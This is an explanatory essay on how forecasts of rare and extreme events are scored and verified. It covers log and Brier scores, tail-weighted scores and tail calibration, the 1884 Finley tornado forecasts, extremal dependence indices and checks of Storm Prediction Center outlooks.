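The log score gives an infinite penalty when an event assigned a probability of zero happens. Many programs avoid this by clipping, which means raising any probability below some floor to that floor. *RCProb* (2026), a paper on extracting simple rules from machine-learning models, clips the probability of the actual outcome at 10⁻¹⁵, which limits the penalty for any one miss to 34.5. It also reports the Brier score, which needs no clipping.

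The floor is arbitrary and can dominate the result. In a set of 1,000 forecasts, one forecast of zero for an event that happens adds 0.035 to the average log score if the floor is 10⁻¹⁵, but only 0.007 if it is 0.1 percent. Understating all 1,000 probabilities tenfold, when the truth is 1 percent, would add an expected 0.014. The single error therefore outweighs the thousand moderate ones under the first floor but not the second, and most readers of a ranking never see which floor was used.

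Clipping can also reward false certainty. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training AI agents to forecast, notes that a log score with a floor is no longer exactly proper. Suppose the floor is 0.1 percent and applies only to the probability given to the actual outcome. A forecaster who says "zero" gets a penalty of 6.9 if the event happens and none if it doesn't. One who says "0.05 percent" gets the same 6.9 if it happens and a small penalty if it doesn't, so "zero" is the better answer. Even above the floor, anyone who believes the chance is below about 0.27 percent expects a better score from saying "zero" than from reporting that belief.

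Limiting the forecast itself avoids this problem. Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1 and 99.9 percent, so nobody can gain by claiming certainty. However, the scores can't distinguish between forecasters who all believe the probability is below 0.1 percent.

Mistakes in recording outcomes also discourage very small probabilities. Suppose an event has a 0.1 percent chance and the organizers record the wrong answer to 1 percent of questions. The chance of a recorded "yes" is then about 1.1 percent, so the best forecast under any proper score, including Brier, is 1.1 percent. Paleka and colleagues calculated the best lower limit for forecasts under the log score, assuming true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. The limit is about 2 percent if 1 percent of answers are wrong, and about 9 percent if 5 percent are wrong. In earlier work, Paleka and other coauthors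 measured error rates of 1 to 5 percent when an AI search service settled the questions.

### What this means for tournament rankings

Most tournaments mix rare events with questions that could go either way. Paleka and colleagues imagine a contest with 50 questions whose base rate is 50 percent and 50 whose base rate is 5 percent. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but assigns 50 percent to all the other questions, for an average Brier score of (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125. A second forecaster assigns 5 percent to every rare question, which scores 0.0475 on average, but has some skill on the 50 percent questions and scores 0.15 on them. Lower Brier scores are better, so the second forecaster wins with an average of about 0.1, even though the first predicted the rare events perfectly.

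Even perfect foresight can only eliminate the loss a forecaster would incur by always stating the base rate. At a base rate of 1 percent, that loss averages 0.0099 per question under the Brier score. When events with 40 percent and 60 percent chances are equally common, telling them apart reduces the average loss by slightly more, 0.01, compared with forecasting 50 percent for all of them.

Switching to the log score helps less here than its weights might suggest. If the second forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.15 on the coin-flip questions with calibrated forecasts of 82 or 18 percent, the average log scores are 0.347 for the first forecaster and 0.338 for the second. The first forecaster still loses narrowly, despite predicting the rare events perfectly. With a base rate of 1 percent instead of 5, the gap would be much wider. The log score heavily penalizes forecasters who badly understate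 small probabilities, but a set of mostly uneventful questions still counts for less than a set of coin flips.

A high rank in a tournament scored by Brier is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster's small probabilities are accurate. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes one such ranking, Prophet Arena, which averages AI models' Brier scores over all events. Luck on the ordinary questions can outweigh the effect of large errors on rare ones. By MacKay's calculation, if two forecasters typically differ by ten percentage points on 100 questions, chance moves the gap between their average Brier scores by up to about 0.01. That is more than 100 times the expected penalty for answering 0.1 percent on every question whose true probability is 1 percent.

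Forecasters' rankings can also change a great deal depending on the scoring rule. Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who had all forecast the same 21 world events. The correlation between their Brier and log rankings was only 0.15, and the person who ranked third under Brier ranked last under log because a few of their confident forecasts were wrong. With so few questions, we can't learn much from either ranking about the accuracy of anyone's 1 percent forecasts.

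Prizes for finishing first also distort forecasts, because they reward rank rather than the score itself. Suppose two contestants are equal except on 20 independent questions where the true chance is 1 percent. One answers 1 percent each time and the other answers zero. There is an 82 percent chance that none of the events happens, in which case the second contestant wins under either score. The winner of a 2022 contest, quoted by Paleka and colleagues, admitted arranging answers "to maximize my probability of winning". MacKay's department at the University of York runs football prediction contests, and the organizers eventually replaced the Brier score with the log score. Some players still forecast results with certainty towards the end and finished with infinitely bad scores.

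## Why can forecasters not be judged only on the disasters that happened?

Forecasting contests score every question, including the many on which nothing happened, but newspapers and courts tend to look at forecasts only after a disaster. In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in and around the Italian city of L'Aquila, and prosecutors later put six scientists and a government official on trial for not warning the public. In October 2012 a court convicted all seven of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. By November 2015 Italy's Supreme Court had cleared the scientists but upheld a reduced two-year sentence for the official.

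*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) cites the trial as an example of a wider problem. If people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a worthwhile strategy. Suppose the chance of a damaging earthquake in some region is 1 percent a year. One seismologist says "1 percent" every year and another says "100 percent". In earthquake years, the first has a Brier score of 0.98 and the second has a perfect score of zero. Over all years, the first averages 0.0099 and the second 0.99.

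After the 2008 financial crisis, the press gave a lot of attention to the economists who had predicted it. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang studied the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters and found that those who were better at predicting extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall. They argued that correctly predicting a rare and extreme event is a sign of poor judgment.

### A forecaster who always predicts too much

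The same problem arises with forecasters who know a good deal and don't simply call every year a disaster. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, which we can think of as river levels measured in standard deviations from the average. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part, with a variance of 1/3, and an unpredictable part, with a variance of 2/3. The "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part and used it as the forecast. The "unconditional" forecaster knew only the long-run average and always forecast zero. The "extremist" knew as much as the perfect forecaster but always added 2.5 to the forecast.

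| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, top 5 percent of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest river levels, because those levels come mostly from the unpredictable part. When the river reached 2, the predictable part averaged only 0.67, so the perfect forecast was 1.33 too low on average. The extremist's forecast averaged 3.17, which was only 1.17 too high. Nobody could have known in advance which of the many days with a modest forecast would bring a flood.

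If the predictable part of the outcome is large enough, the perfect forecaster also scores best when judged only on extreme events. The dilemma is therefore worst where forecasters can predict little, and Lerch and colleagues suggest earthquakes and the economy as examples.

Sorting the cases by forecast, as a calibration graph does, avoids the problem. The river's level averages 1 on the days when the perfect forecaster said "1", but 0.5 on the days when the extremist said "3", which exposes the extremist's error. We can therefore fairly ask how often disaster followed when a forecaster called it likely. Asking only what the forecaster had said before the disasters that happened is misleading, because if those disasters were hard to predict, even an ideal forecaster will have given most of them a low probability.

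The effect also appears in real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. For growth in the current quarter, a model that allowed volatility to change over time had an average log score of 0.83, better than the 1.04 of a simpler model with constant volatility. On the tenth or so of quarters with the weakest growth, the simpler model did better, scoring 1.63 against 2.02. On the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed, absurdly, to forecast inflation better four quarters ahead than in the current quarter.

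### Why extra weight on disasters distorts forecasts

A tempting compromise is to score every case but count the disasters more heavily. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 1 percent chance of a flood, and a manager multiplies the score by 99 if the flood comes and by 1 if it doesn't. The forecaster's expected score is then the same, up to a constant, as it would be under the ordinary score if the chance of a flood were

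(0.01 × 99) / (0.01 × 99 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.5

So the best answer is "50 percent", whichever proper score the manager started with. If the manager leaves out years without floods, the best answer is "100 percent".

The same thing happens with quantities such as wind speed or rainfall, where a forecast is a distribution with a density *f*(*y*) that shows how likely values near *y* are. If a forecaster believes the density is *g*(*y*), and the score is multiplied by a weight *w*(*y*) that depends on the outcome, the forecast *f*(*y*) with the best expected score is proportional to *w*(*y*)*g*(*y*). This forecast exaggerates the probability of outcomes with larger weights, so the weighted score is no longer proper. The weights on decision thresholds in the Brier and log scores don't cause this problem, because they don't depend on the outcome.

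### Scores that stress extremes and stay proper

The usual score for a quantity such as wind speed is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Let *F*(*z*) be the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most *z*. For each possible *z*, this is an ordinary yes-or-no forecast with a Brier score. The CRPS adds up those Brier scores over all values of *z*:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*

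where 1{*y* ≤ *z*} is 1 if the outcome *y* was at most *z* and 0 otherwise. The threshold-weighted CRPS puts a weight inside the sum:

threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ *w*(*z*) (*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*})² d*z*

To emphasise storms, one can set the weight *w*(*z*) to 1 for wind speeds above 30 metres per second and to 0 for lower ones. Forecasts for calm days are still scored, so the extremist is penalised for false alarms. For example, forecasting a 30 percent chance of wind above 35 metres per second for a day that stayed calm incurs a penalty of 0.09 at that speed.

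Cees Diks, Valentyn Panchenko and Dick van Dijk proposed two similar adaptations of the log score, which for a continuous quantity is −ln *f*(*y*). The first is the conditional likelihood score:

−*w*(*y*) ln [ *f*(*y*) / ∫ *w*(*z*)*f*(*z*) d*z* ]

With a weight of 1 above some level and 0 below it, this score is zero on calm days. On stormy days it grades the forecast of the storm's strength, given that a storm occurred. It therefore uses only the disasters, and it stays proper because it doesn't depend on the probability the forecaster gave to a disaster. A forecaster who overstates the chance of a storm tenfold is not penalized if their distribution of storm strengths is right.

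The censored likelihood score also grades the chance of a storm:

−*w*(*y*) ln *f*(*y*) − (1 − *w*(*y*)) ln [ 1 − ∫ *w*(*z*)*f*(*z*) d*z* ]

With the same weights, a stormy day gets the ordinary log score. Any other day, however calm, gets minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to "no storm".

Lerch and colleagues tried all three scores on their simulated forecasters, who now gave full distributions instead of single numbers. The weights began at 1.64, a level the outcomes exceed 5 percent of the time.

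| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, top 5 percent only | Threshold-weighted CRPS | Conditional likelihood | Censored likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 | under 0.001 | 0.164 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 | 0.002 | 0.204 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 | 0.093 | 2.205 |

Every weighted score puts the perfect forecaster first and the extremist last. In the economic data, the threshold-weighted CRPS again favored the model with changing volatility, by 0.052 to 0.062 for growth in the current quarter. (Yes-or-no storm warnings, which have no size to grade, need other scores.)

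### How much data the weighted scores need

The threshold-weighted CRPS barely separates the perfect forecaster (0.018) from the unconditional one (0.019) in that table. Even a proper score may need a very large sample before it is likely to rank the better forecaster first.

A theorem from 1933 suggests that focusing on extremes often makes this worse. Suppose two forecasters issue the densities *f*₀ and *f*₁, and one of them is exactly right. The Neyman-Pearson lemma says that, among all tests with the same chance of wrongly rejecting *f*₀, the one most likely to reject it when *f*₁ is right adds up

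ln *f*₁(*y*) − ln *f*₀(*y*)

over all the outcomes and rejects *f*₀ if the total is high enough. That total is the difference between the two forecasters' ordinary log scores. A test that throws away the details of ordinary outcomes can't do better, and it may do much worse.

Lerch and colleagues checked this with outcomes from a normal distribution and a rival forecast with the same mean and variance but heavier tails. They chose sample sizes so that about five outcomes would fall in the region of interest. When that region was far out in the tail, tests based on the ordinary log score detected the wrong forecast much more often than tests based on the weighted scores.

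The lemma applies only if one of the forecasts is exactly right, which is rare in practice. In a second experiment, neither forecast was exactly right, and the two differed only for outcomes above zero. With 100 outcomes from a light-tailed distribution, the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood score favored the better forecast more often as the threshold rose. With outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution, raising the threshold made both scores favor the better forecast less often and the one whose tail was too light more often.

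This happens because often no outcome exceeds a high threshold. If outcomes exceed it 0.1 percent of the time, there is a 90 percent chance that none of 100 will. Both scores are then better for whichever forecaster gave less probability to outcomes above the threshold, even if that forecaster badly understated the danger. Lerch and colleagues suspect that the success with light-tailed outcomes had the same cause, since the forecast with the lighter tail happened to be the better one in that case.

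Weighted scores can still be justified. Someone who runs a flood barrier may not care who forecasts ordinary river levels better, and the unweighted log score could favor a forecaster who is good at those but poor at floods. But the user should choose the threshold before seeing the results. Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, simulated one forecaster who always issued the long-run distribution and another who knew each day's conditions but overstated the expected outcome by half. The forecasters' ranking switched at a threshold of about the 96th percentile, so the first could look better just by reporting results only for higher thresholds.

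### Why no score guarantees the right tail

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that no proper score guarantees a minimum penalty for getting the tail wrong. Even with unlimited data, a forecast's tail can be wrong by an enormous factor while its expected score is arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution.

The construction is simple. Let *G* be the true distribution and *H* one with a heavier tail, and let the forecast be a mixture, *F* = λ*H* + (1 − λ)*G*, with a very small λ. Far enough out, *H* gives so much more probability than *G* that even a tiny share of it makes the forecast many times too high. To see what this does to the score, write S(*F*, *G*) for the expected score of forecast *F* when the outcomes follow *G*. If the outcomes followed *F*, then *F* would be the best possible forecast, and in particular no worse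 than *G*:

λS(*F*, *H*) + (1 − λ)S(*F*, *G*) ≤ λS(*G*, *H*) + (1 − λ)S(*G*, *G*)

Since *H* is the best forecast of outcomes that follow *H*, S(*F*, *H*) is at least S(*H*, *H*). Substituting this and rearranging gives

S(*F*, *G*) − S(*G*, *G*) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × [S(*G*, *H*) − S(*H*, *H*)]

The term in square brackets doesn't depend on λ, so if it is finite, the penalty for using the wrong forecast approaches zero as λ does.

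Suppose the chance of a storm causing more than *y* million dollars of damage is e^(−*y*), and the heavier-tailed alternative is 1/(1 + *y*)². Average damage is $1 million under both distributions. If λ is 0.001, the mixture puts the chance of damage above $20 million at about 2 in a million, while the true chance is about 2 in a billion. The true distribution has an expected CRPS of 0.5, and the mixture's is worse by only about 0.00000003.

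That forecast overstates the danger, but Taillardat and colleagues had already shown that the CRPS can miss understatement as well. Their construction keeps the true distribution up to some high level *u* and replaces everything beyond it with a thinner tail. The expected CRPS then changes by at most

2 × P(*Y* > *u*)² × (average amount by which *Y* exceeds *u* when it does)

In the storm example, if *u* is the damage that one storm in a thousand exceeds, the change is at most 0.000002, no matter how thin the new tail is. A similar bound holds for the weighted score, so threshold weights do not remove the problem.

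Using several scores at once doesn't help much either. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) proved that if a collection of proper scores guaranteed a minimum penalty for every tail that is too heavy, its penalties for tails that are too light would have no upper limit. Such a collection could distinguish correct forecasts from incorrect ones, but it would be useless for ranking real forecasts, which are all imperfect.

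These theorems concern the tail as a whole, however far out it goes. Evaluators can still check the forecast probability of passing one fixed level, such as 100 millimetres of rain in a day, if they have enough days of data. The main obstacle there is again the small number of events. Brehmer and Strokorb note that people often need a high percentile in practice, or the average loss beyond one, and that scores work better for these.

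### Checking the tail directly

Allen and colleagues proposed testing the calibration of the tail separately from the overall score. Their method borrows from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with very large or very small values. It splits the chance of an extreme outcome into two factors, for a high threshold *t* and an excess *x*:

P(*Y* > *t* + *x*) = P(*Y* > *t*) × P(*Y* > *t* + *x*, given that *Y* > *t*)

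For a wide class of distributions, the second factor takes nearly the same form once the threshold is high enough, known as the generalized Pareto distribution:

(1 + ξ*x*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and falls off like a power of *x*. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*x*/σ), and if it is negative, there is a largest possible value. Statisticians can estimate σ and ξ from moderately extreme events and extrapolate to larger ones, but small errors in ξ greatly change the estimated probabilities. For example, the chance that the excess is more than ten times σ is 0.0045 percent if ξ is 0 and 0.67 percent if ξ is 0.25.

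Tail calibration requires forecasters to get both factors right. The first check, of occurrence, divides the number of outcomes above the threshold by the number that the forecasts implied:

(number of *y*ᵢ above *t*) / Σ (1 − *F*ᵢ(*t*))

The sum includes every forecast, whether or not an extreme event followed. A ratio above 1 means that the forecasters understated the chance of passing the threshold. The extremist in the river simulation would fail this check, because the extremist's forecasts imply about 8,000 levels above 1.64 in 10,000 cases and only about 500 occur.

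The second check, of severity, uses only the outcomes that passed the threshold. For each one it calculates

(*F*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ) − *F*ᵢ(*t*)) / (1 − *F*ᵢ(*t*))

which is the probability the forecaster gave, once the threshold was passed, to an outcome no larger than the one that occurred. Suppose a forecaster gave a 2 percent chance of more than 10 millimetres of rain and a 0.5 percent chance of more than 15, and exactly 15 fell. The value is (0.995 − 0.98)/0.02 = 0.75. If the forecasts are right, a tenth of these values should fall in each tenth of the range from 0 to 1. Too many values near 1 mean that the tail is too light.

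Neither check is enough alone. A forecaster who gives every level above the threshold ten times too much probability still passes the severity check, because it divides those probabilities by the total probability of exceeding the threshold, which is also ten times too high. Another forecaster might predict the right number of floods but get their sizes wrong.

Allen and colleagues applied the checks to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. Each forecast was based on 51 runs of a weather model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Taking the share of runs that exceed a given amount of rain as its probability gives zero for anything heavier than the wettest run. The researchers therefore also used the runs to fit two smooth distributions, a logistic and a generalized extreme value distribution, the second of which can have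 a heavier tail.

Both versions looked well calibrated by the ordinary check, and the logistic one had a CRPS about 1 percent better. But its tail was much too light, so its forecasts of heavy rain were unreliable. Anyone who chose between them by average score would have picked the wrong one for flood warnings.

The other version did much better but did not pass every test. A low *p*-value is evidence against calibration. At 10 millimetres, which about 1 percent of the measurements exceed, the *p*-value was 0.13 for occurrence and 0.01 for severity. At 15 millimetres, which about 0.5 percent exceed, the values were 0.04 and 0.83. The tests assumed that the forecasts were independent, but one storm can bring heavy rain to many stations, so the low values probably overstate the evidence against this version. Even with more than 80,000 forecasts, the study tested probabilities only down to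 about half a percent.

### Training models for the tail

Statistical weather models usually learn by minimizing an average score on past data. Errors in forecasting rare extremes have little effect on that score, so training may not correct them. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, trained 100 neural networks to forecast wind speeds at 124 weather stations, mostly in the UK. The networks had the same design and data, so they differed only through randomness in training. Their CRPS and overall calibration were nearly identical, but some were reasonably well calibrated for strong winds and others were badly miscalibrated.

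The researchers then added either a penalty for poor tail calibration or the threshold-weighted CRPS to the loss that the models minimized. They defined strong winds as those above 12.5 metres per second, about the top 2.5 percent. The table shows how the changes affected a simpler model without a neural network, on forecasts from 2021 and early 2022.

| Added to the CRPS in training | Error in tail calibration | Error in overall calibration | CRPS |
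|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for poor tail calibration | 65% lower | 187% higher | 4.8% worse |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | 45% lower | 14% higher | 0.1% worse |

The overall error rose by 187 percent, but it started small, and the tail error fell by more in absolute terms. The model still traded worse forecasts of ordinary winds for better forecasts of strong ones. For the neural networks, the threshold-weighted CRPS cut the average tail error by 49 percent, while the direct penalty cut it by only 2 percent. A weighted score can therefore be useful in training even where it is a weak test of finished forecasts.

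Retraining requires access to the model. Recalibration, the alternative, adjusts finished forecasts using past errors, but Allen and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that no recalibration methods existed for tails. Both approaches need examples of the extremes they are meant to correct. Wessel and colleagues wanted to study stronger, more damaging winds but did not have enough data.

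## How are forecasts of rare severe weather checked?

In the spring of 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps made tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, usually twice a day. Each forecast said whether conditions in the district favored tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results into one table:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
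|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley graded the forecasts by the percentage that were correct, which comes to 96.6 percent overall. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2 percent of the time.

Finley's forecasts still contained information. A hundred tornado forecasts issued at random would have caught about two tornadoes, while Finley's caught 28. A tornado followed 28 percent of the "tornado" forecasts and only 0.85 percent of the "no tornado" forecasts. If Finley had stated those two probabilities, the average Brier score would have been 0.0153, better than the 0.0179 for always forecasting the base rate of 1.8 percent. This comparison slightly favors Finley because the two probabilities were calculated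 from the same outcomes used to score them. If we treat the original forecasts as certainties, they score 0.034, worse than the 0.018 for never forecasting a tornado.

### Grading yes-or-no forecasts

Meteorologists have built dozens of measures from tables like Finley's. Call the number of hits *a*, false alarms *b*, misses *c* and correct "no" forecasts *d*. Four of the most common measures are

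- hit rate: *H* = *a*/(*a* + *c*) = 28/51 = 0.55
- false alarm rate: *F* = *b*/(*b* + *d*) = 72/2,752 = 0.026
- critical success index: CSI = *a*/(*a* + *b* + *c*) = 28/123 = 0.23
- frequency bias: *B* = (*a* + *b*)/(*a* + *c*) = 100/51 = 1.96

The critical success index ignores correct "no" forecasts, so a forecaster can't raise it by never forecasting a tornado. Finley forecast tornadoes about twice as often as they occurred, a frequency bias of about 2. His false alarm rate was tiny because it is measured as a share of all tornado-free cases, which are very common, but 72 percent of his tornado forecasts were false alarms.

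Gilbert proposed the critical success index in 1884, along with a version that subtracts the hits expected by chance. Finley's forecasts score 0.216 on the second version. The philosopher Charles Peirce preferred *H* − *F*, which gives 0.523. The odds ratio is the odds of a tornado after a "yes" (28 to 72) divided by the odds after a "no" (23 to 2,680), which is about 45. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian research centre, misreads this as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit.

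### Why the scores fall as events get rarer

The critical success index can also be written as

CSI = *H*/(1 + *B* − *H*)

If a forecaster predicts about as many events as occur, *B* stays near 1, and the index falls whenever the hit rate, *H*, does. Peirce's measure falls too, because *F* approaches zero for rare events and leaves only *H*. Hit rates do fall in practice. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008) wrote in *The extreme dependency score* that nobody had documented a weather forecasting system whose hit rate levelled off above zero as the event became rarer.

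The falling scores reflect a real difficulty, since forecasters catch a smaller share of rarer events. But scores near zero can also suggest that nobody has any skill at forecasting extremes, and they make a good system hard to tell from a poor one. Stephenson and colleagues therefore looked at how fast the hit rate falls. They assumed that, for a small base rate *p*, the frequency bias settles at a constant and the hit rate follows a power law:

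*H* ≈ κ*p*^(1/η − 1)

Here κ is a constant and η, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly hits disappear. Random forecasts have η = 1/2, so their hit rate falls in proportion to the base rate, while perfect forecasts have η = 1 and a hit rate that doesn't fall.

The idea was tested on 6,266 UK Met Office forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland, made between 1998 and 2003. The exponent 1/η − 1 was about 0.21 for the Met Office's forecasts and 0.48 for a simple rule that predicts the next six hours will be like the last six. Under the power law, when the event becomes ten times rarer, the hit rate falls to about three-fifths of its earlier value for the Met Office, a third for the simple rule and a tenth for random forecasts.

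### The extremal dependence scores

The extreme dependency score, or EDS, turns this rate of decline into a number:

EDS = 2 ln *p* / ln(*Hp*) − 1 = (ln *p* − ln *H*) / (ln *p* + ln *H*)

As events become rarer, the score approaches 2η − 1, which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for random ones. Higher is better for this score and the others in its family. It settled near 0.65 for the Met Office and 0.35 for the simple rule.

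The next table shows an imaginary forecaster whose hit rate is exactly *p*^0.212 and who always predicts the right number of events. As the base rate drops from 10 percent to 0.01 percent, the forecaster's critical success index falls by more than four-fifths, while the odds ratio rises more than fiftyfold. A reader who looked at only one of these measures could conclude that the forecaster is much worse, or much better, at predicting extremes.

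| Base rate | Hit rate | CSI | Odds ratio | EDS | EDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.44 | 35 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 1% | 0.38 | 0.23 | 95 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 0.1% | 0.23 | 0.13 | 390 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 0.01% | 0.14 | 0.08 | 1,900 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The last column shows the extremal dependence index, a later score that corrects two faults in EDS. First, EDS does not account for false alarms, so a forecaster who predicts a tornado in every district every day has a hit rate of 1 and a perfect EDS. Ferro and Stephenson show in *Extremal Dependence Indices* that a forecaster maximizes expected EDS by predicting the event whenever it has any chance of happening.

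Second, EDS changes with the base rate even when the forecaster performs just as well as before. In one of Ferro and Stephenson's examples, the hit rate is 0.55 and the false alarm rate is 0.05 in two periods, but the event happens 10 percent of the time in the first and 30 percent in the second. EDS falls from 0.59 to 0.34, so a service that tracked it could mistake a stormy decade for a decline in skill.

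Ferro and Stephenson's solution was to replace the base rate with the false alarm rate:

EDI = (ln *F* − ln *H*) / (ln *F* + ln *H*)

They also proposed a symmetric version, SEDI, which stays the same if we relabel events as non-events:

SEDI = [ln *F* − ln *H* − ln(1 − *F*) + ln(1 − *H*)] / [ln *F* + ln *H* + ln(1 − *F*) + ln(1 − *H*)]

In the example with two periods, EDI stays at 0.67 and SEDI at 0.71.

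Finley's table gives an EDS of 0.74, an EDI of 0.72 and a SEDI of 0.75. With only 51 tornadoes, the 95 percent interval for EDS runs from about 0.65 to 0.83, and even that assumes the tornadoes were independent.

These values were also calculated without following Ferro and Stephenson's main rule, which is to make the number of forecast events equal the number of observed events before calculating any of the scores. This is easy for rainfall, because one can change the amount that counts as a forecast of heavy rain. Finley issued 49 too many tornado forecasts and didn't rank them. If we drop 49 at random, about 14 hits remain and EDS falls to 0.52. If Finley could have identified and dropped 49 of the false alarms, EDS would stay at 0.74. A fair figure is probably between the two.

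Matching the frequencies also removes any evidence about calibration, because the extremal dependence scores then depend only on how a forecaster ranks the days. Like other measures of discrimination, they can't show whether events given a 1 percent chance happen 1 percent of the time.

The choice of measure also affects when a forecaster should issue a warning, a problem that Nikolopoulos (2025) examines in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*. Some common measures push the best threshold towards never warning, or always warning, as events become rarer. Nikolopoulos proposes *H*/(α*F* + 1 − α), where α sets how much false alarms matter. But with α at one half, doubling Finley's false alarms would lower this score by only 2 or 3 percent, while the critical success index would fall by more than a third. Nikolopoulos defends this leniency by assuming that the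 harm from missing an event grows in proportion to its rarity. Where that isn't true, it makes sense for the best threshold to change as events become rarer.

### Getting a large sample from a map

Modern tornado forecasters state probabilities, and they have far more cases than Finley had. The US Storm Prediction Center publishes maps of the chance of a tornado within about 40 kilometres of any point. The current day's map has contours at 2, 5, 10, 15, 30, 45 and 60 percent. In *Probabilistic Verification of Storm Prediction Center Convective Outlooks*, Herman, Nielsen and Schumacher converted 2,922 of these daily maps, from 2009 to 2016, into values on a grid with points 80 kilometres apart. Roughly 1,200 points cover the contiguous United States, so the eight years of maps provide about 3.5 million forecasts.

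Forecasters of solar flares can't do this, because there is only one Sun. *Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)* (2025) covers more than 25 years, but its calibration curves for the strongest class of flare are still irregular where there are few forecasts. The curves show that these flares happened less often than forecast, especially when the stated probability was above 20 percent.

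The 3.5 million tornado forecasts provide much less evidence than 3.5 million independent forecasts would, because one storm system can produce tornadoes at many neighbouring points. If a contour encloses 100 points and the correlation between each pair of outcomes is 0.05, the effective sample size is about 17. Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole days or storms instead of single points. They draw storms at random from the record, with replacement, recalculate the score, and repeat this a thousand times or more. The spread of the results shows how much the score depends on which storms happened to occur.

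Pooling can also hide differences between places. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by verification specialists, warns that combining unlike cases can make forecasts look more skilful than they are. For example, someone who knew only that tornadoes are more common in Oklahoma than in Nevada could distinguish tornado cases from others fairly well across the country, but couldn't help an Oklahoman decide what to do today. Herman and colleagues found that the outlooks were generally most skilful on the Great Plains and in the Midwest. In the West, southern Texas and the Atlantic Southeast, they often did worse than forecasts based on local climate records.

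Most places have no severe weather on most days, so a weather service may grade only the forecasts of extreme weather. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) shows that forecasters can exploit this rule. If the service grades only the hours for which a system forecasts at least 20 millimetres of rain, the system's developers can keep any hour from being graded by forecasting 19.9 millimetres. Tail-weighted scores prevent this because they include every case.

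### Are the low probabilities right?

The Storm Prediction Center's own staff checked its tornado outlooks from 2006 to 2017. Dean, Thompson and Smith, in *Relating Convective Mode Information to SPC Tornado Outlook Verification*, added up the area assigned each probability and calculated what share of it lay near a tornado. On average, that share was close to the stated probability at every level, including 2 percent.

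But the 2 and 5 percent forecasts were right on average only because a few outlooks had far more tornadoes than forecast, while most had fewer. For example, 100 outlooks might each give 100 points a 2 percent chance of a nearby tornado. If a tornado comes near one point on each of 90 days and near 11 points on each of the other ten, the overall rate is exactly 2 percent. Without those ten days, it would be 1 percent. A record covering only a few seasons could therefore make the same forecasters' probabilities look much too high or much too low, depending on whether it included a big outbreak.

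Herman and colleagues were less favorable, finding that tornadoes were consistently more common than the outlooks implied. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Dean and colleagues used every update issued during the day, while Herman and colleagues used only the one issued at 1300 UTC, early in the American morning. The contours are also ambiguous. The area between the 2 and 5 percent lines could mean 2 percent throughout or a gradual rise from 2 to 5. If the actual tornado rate there were 3 percent, the forecast would look too low under the first reading but reasonable under the second. Herman and colleagues tried both readings. The choice changed the results substantially, but the tornado forecasts were too low either way.

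We can learn little from either study about probabilities below 2 percent, because the maps don't show them. In Dean and colleagues' data, the area at 2 percent or above generally contained at least 80 percent of the tornadoes from the two main types of storm, so up to a fifth struck places where the map showed no number. The forecasts could still be right, because a very large area with a small chance at each point will have some tornadoes. But nobody can check whether the forecasters would have said 1 percent or 0.1 percent there.

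*A new paradigm for medium-range severe weather forecasts* (2022) compared the center's medium-range outlooks with forecasts from random forests, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees. The center's outlooks were generally well calibrated until the eighth day. The random forests were reliable at low probabilities, but at probabilities above 15 percent, severe weather happened more often than forecast.

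### Checking AI weather models on extremes

Researchers use the same calibration graphs for AI models that produce probabilities. *Improving Medium Range Severe Weather Prediction through Transformer Post-processing* (2025) tested a neural network that turns AI weather forecasts into probabilities of severe weather three to six days ahead. The probabilities were generally reliable, though some of the higher ones were too low.

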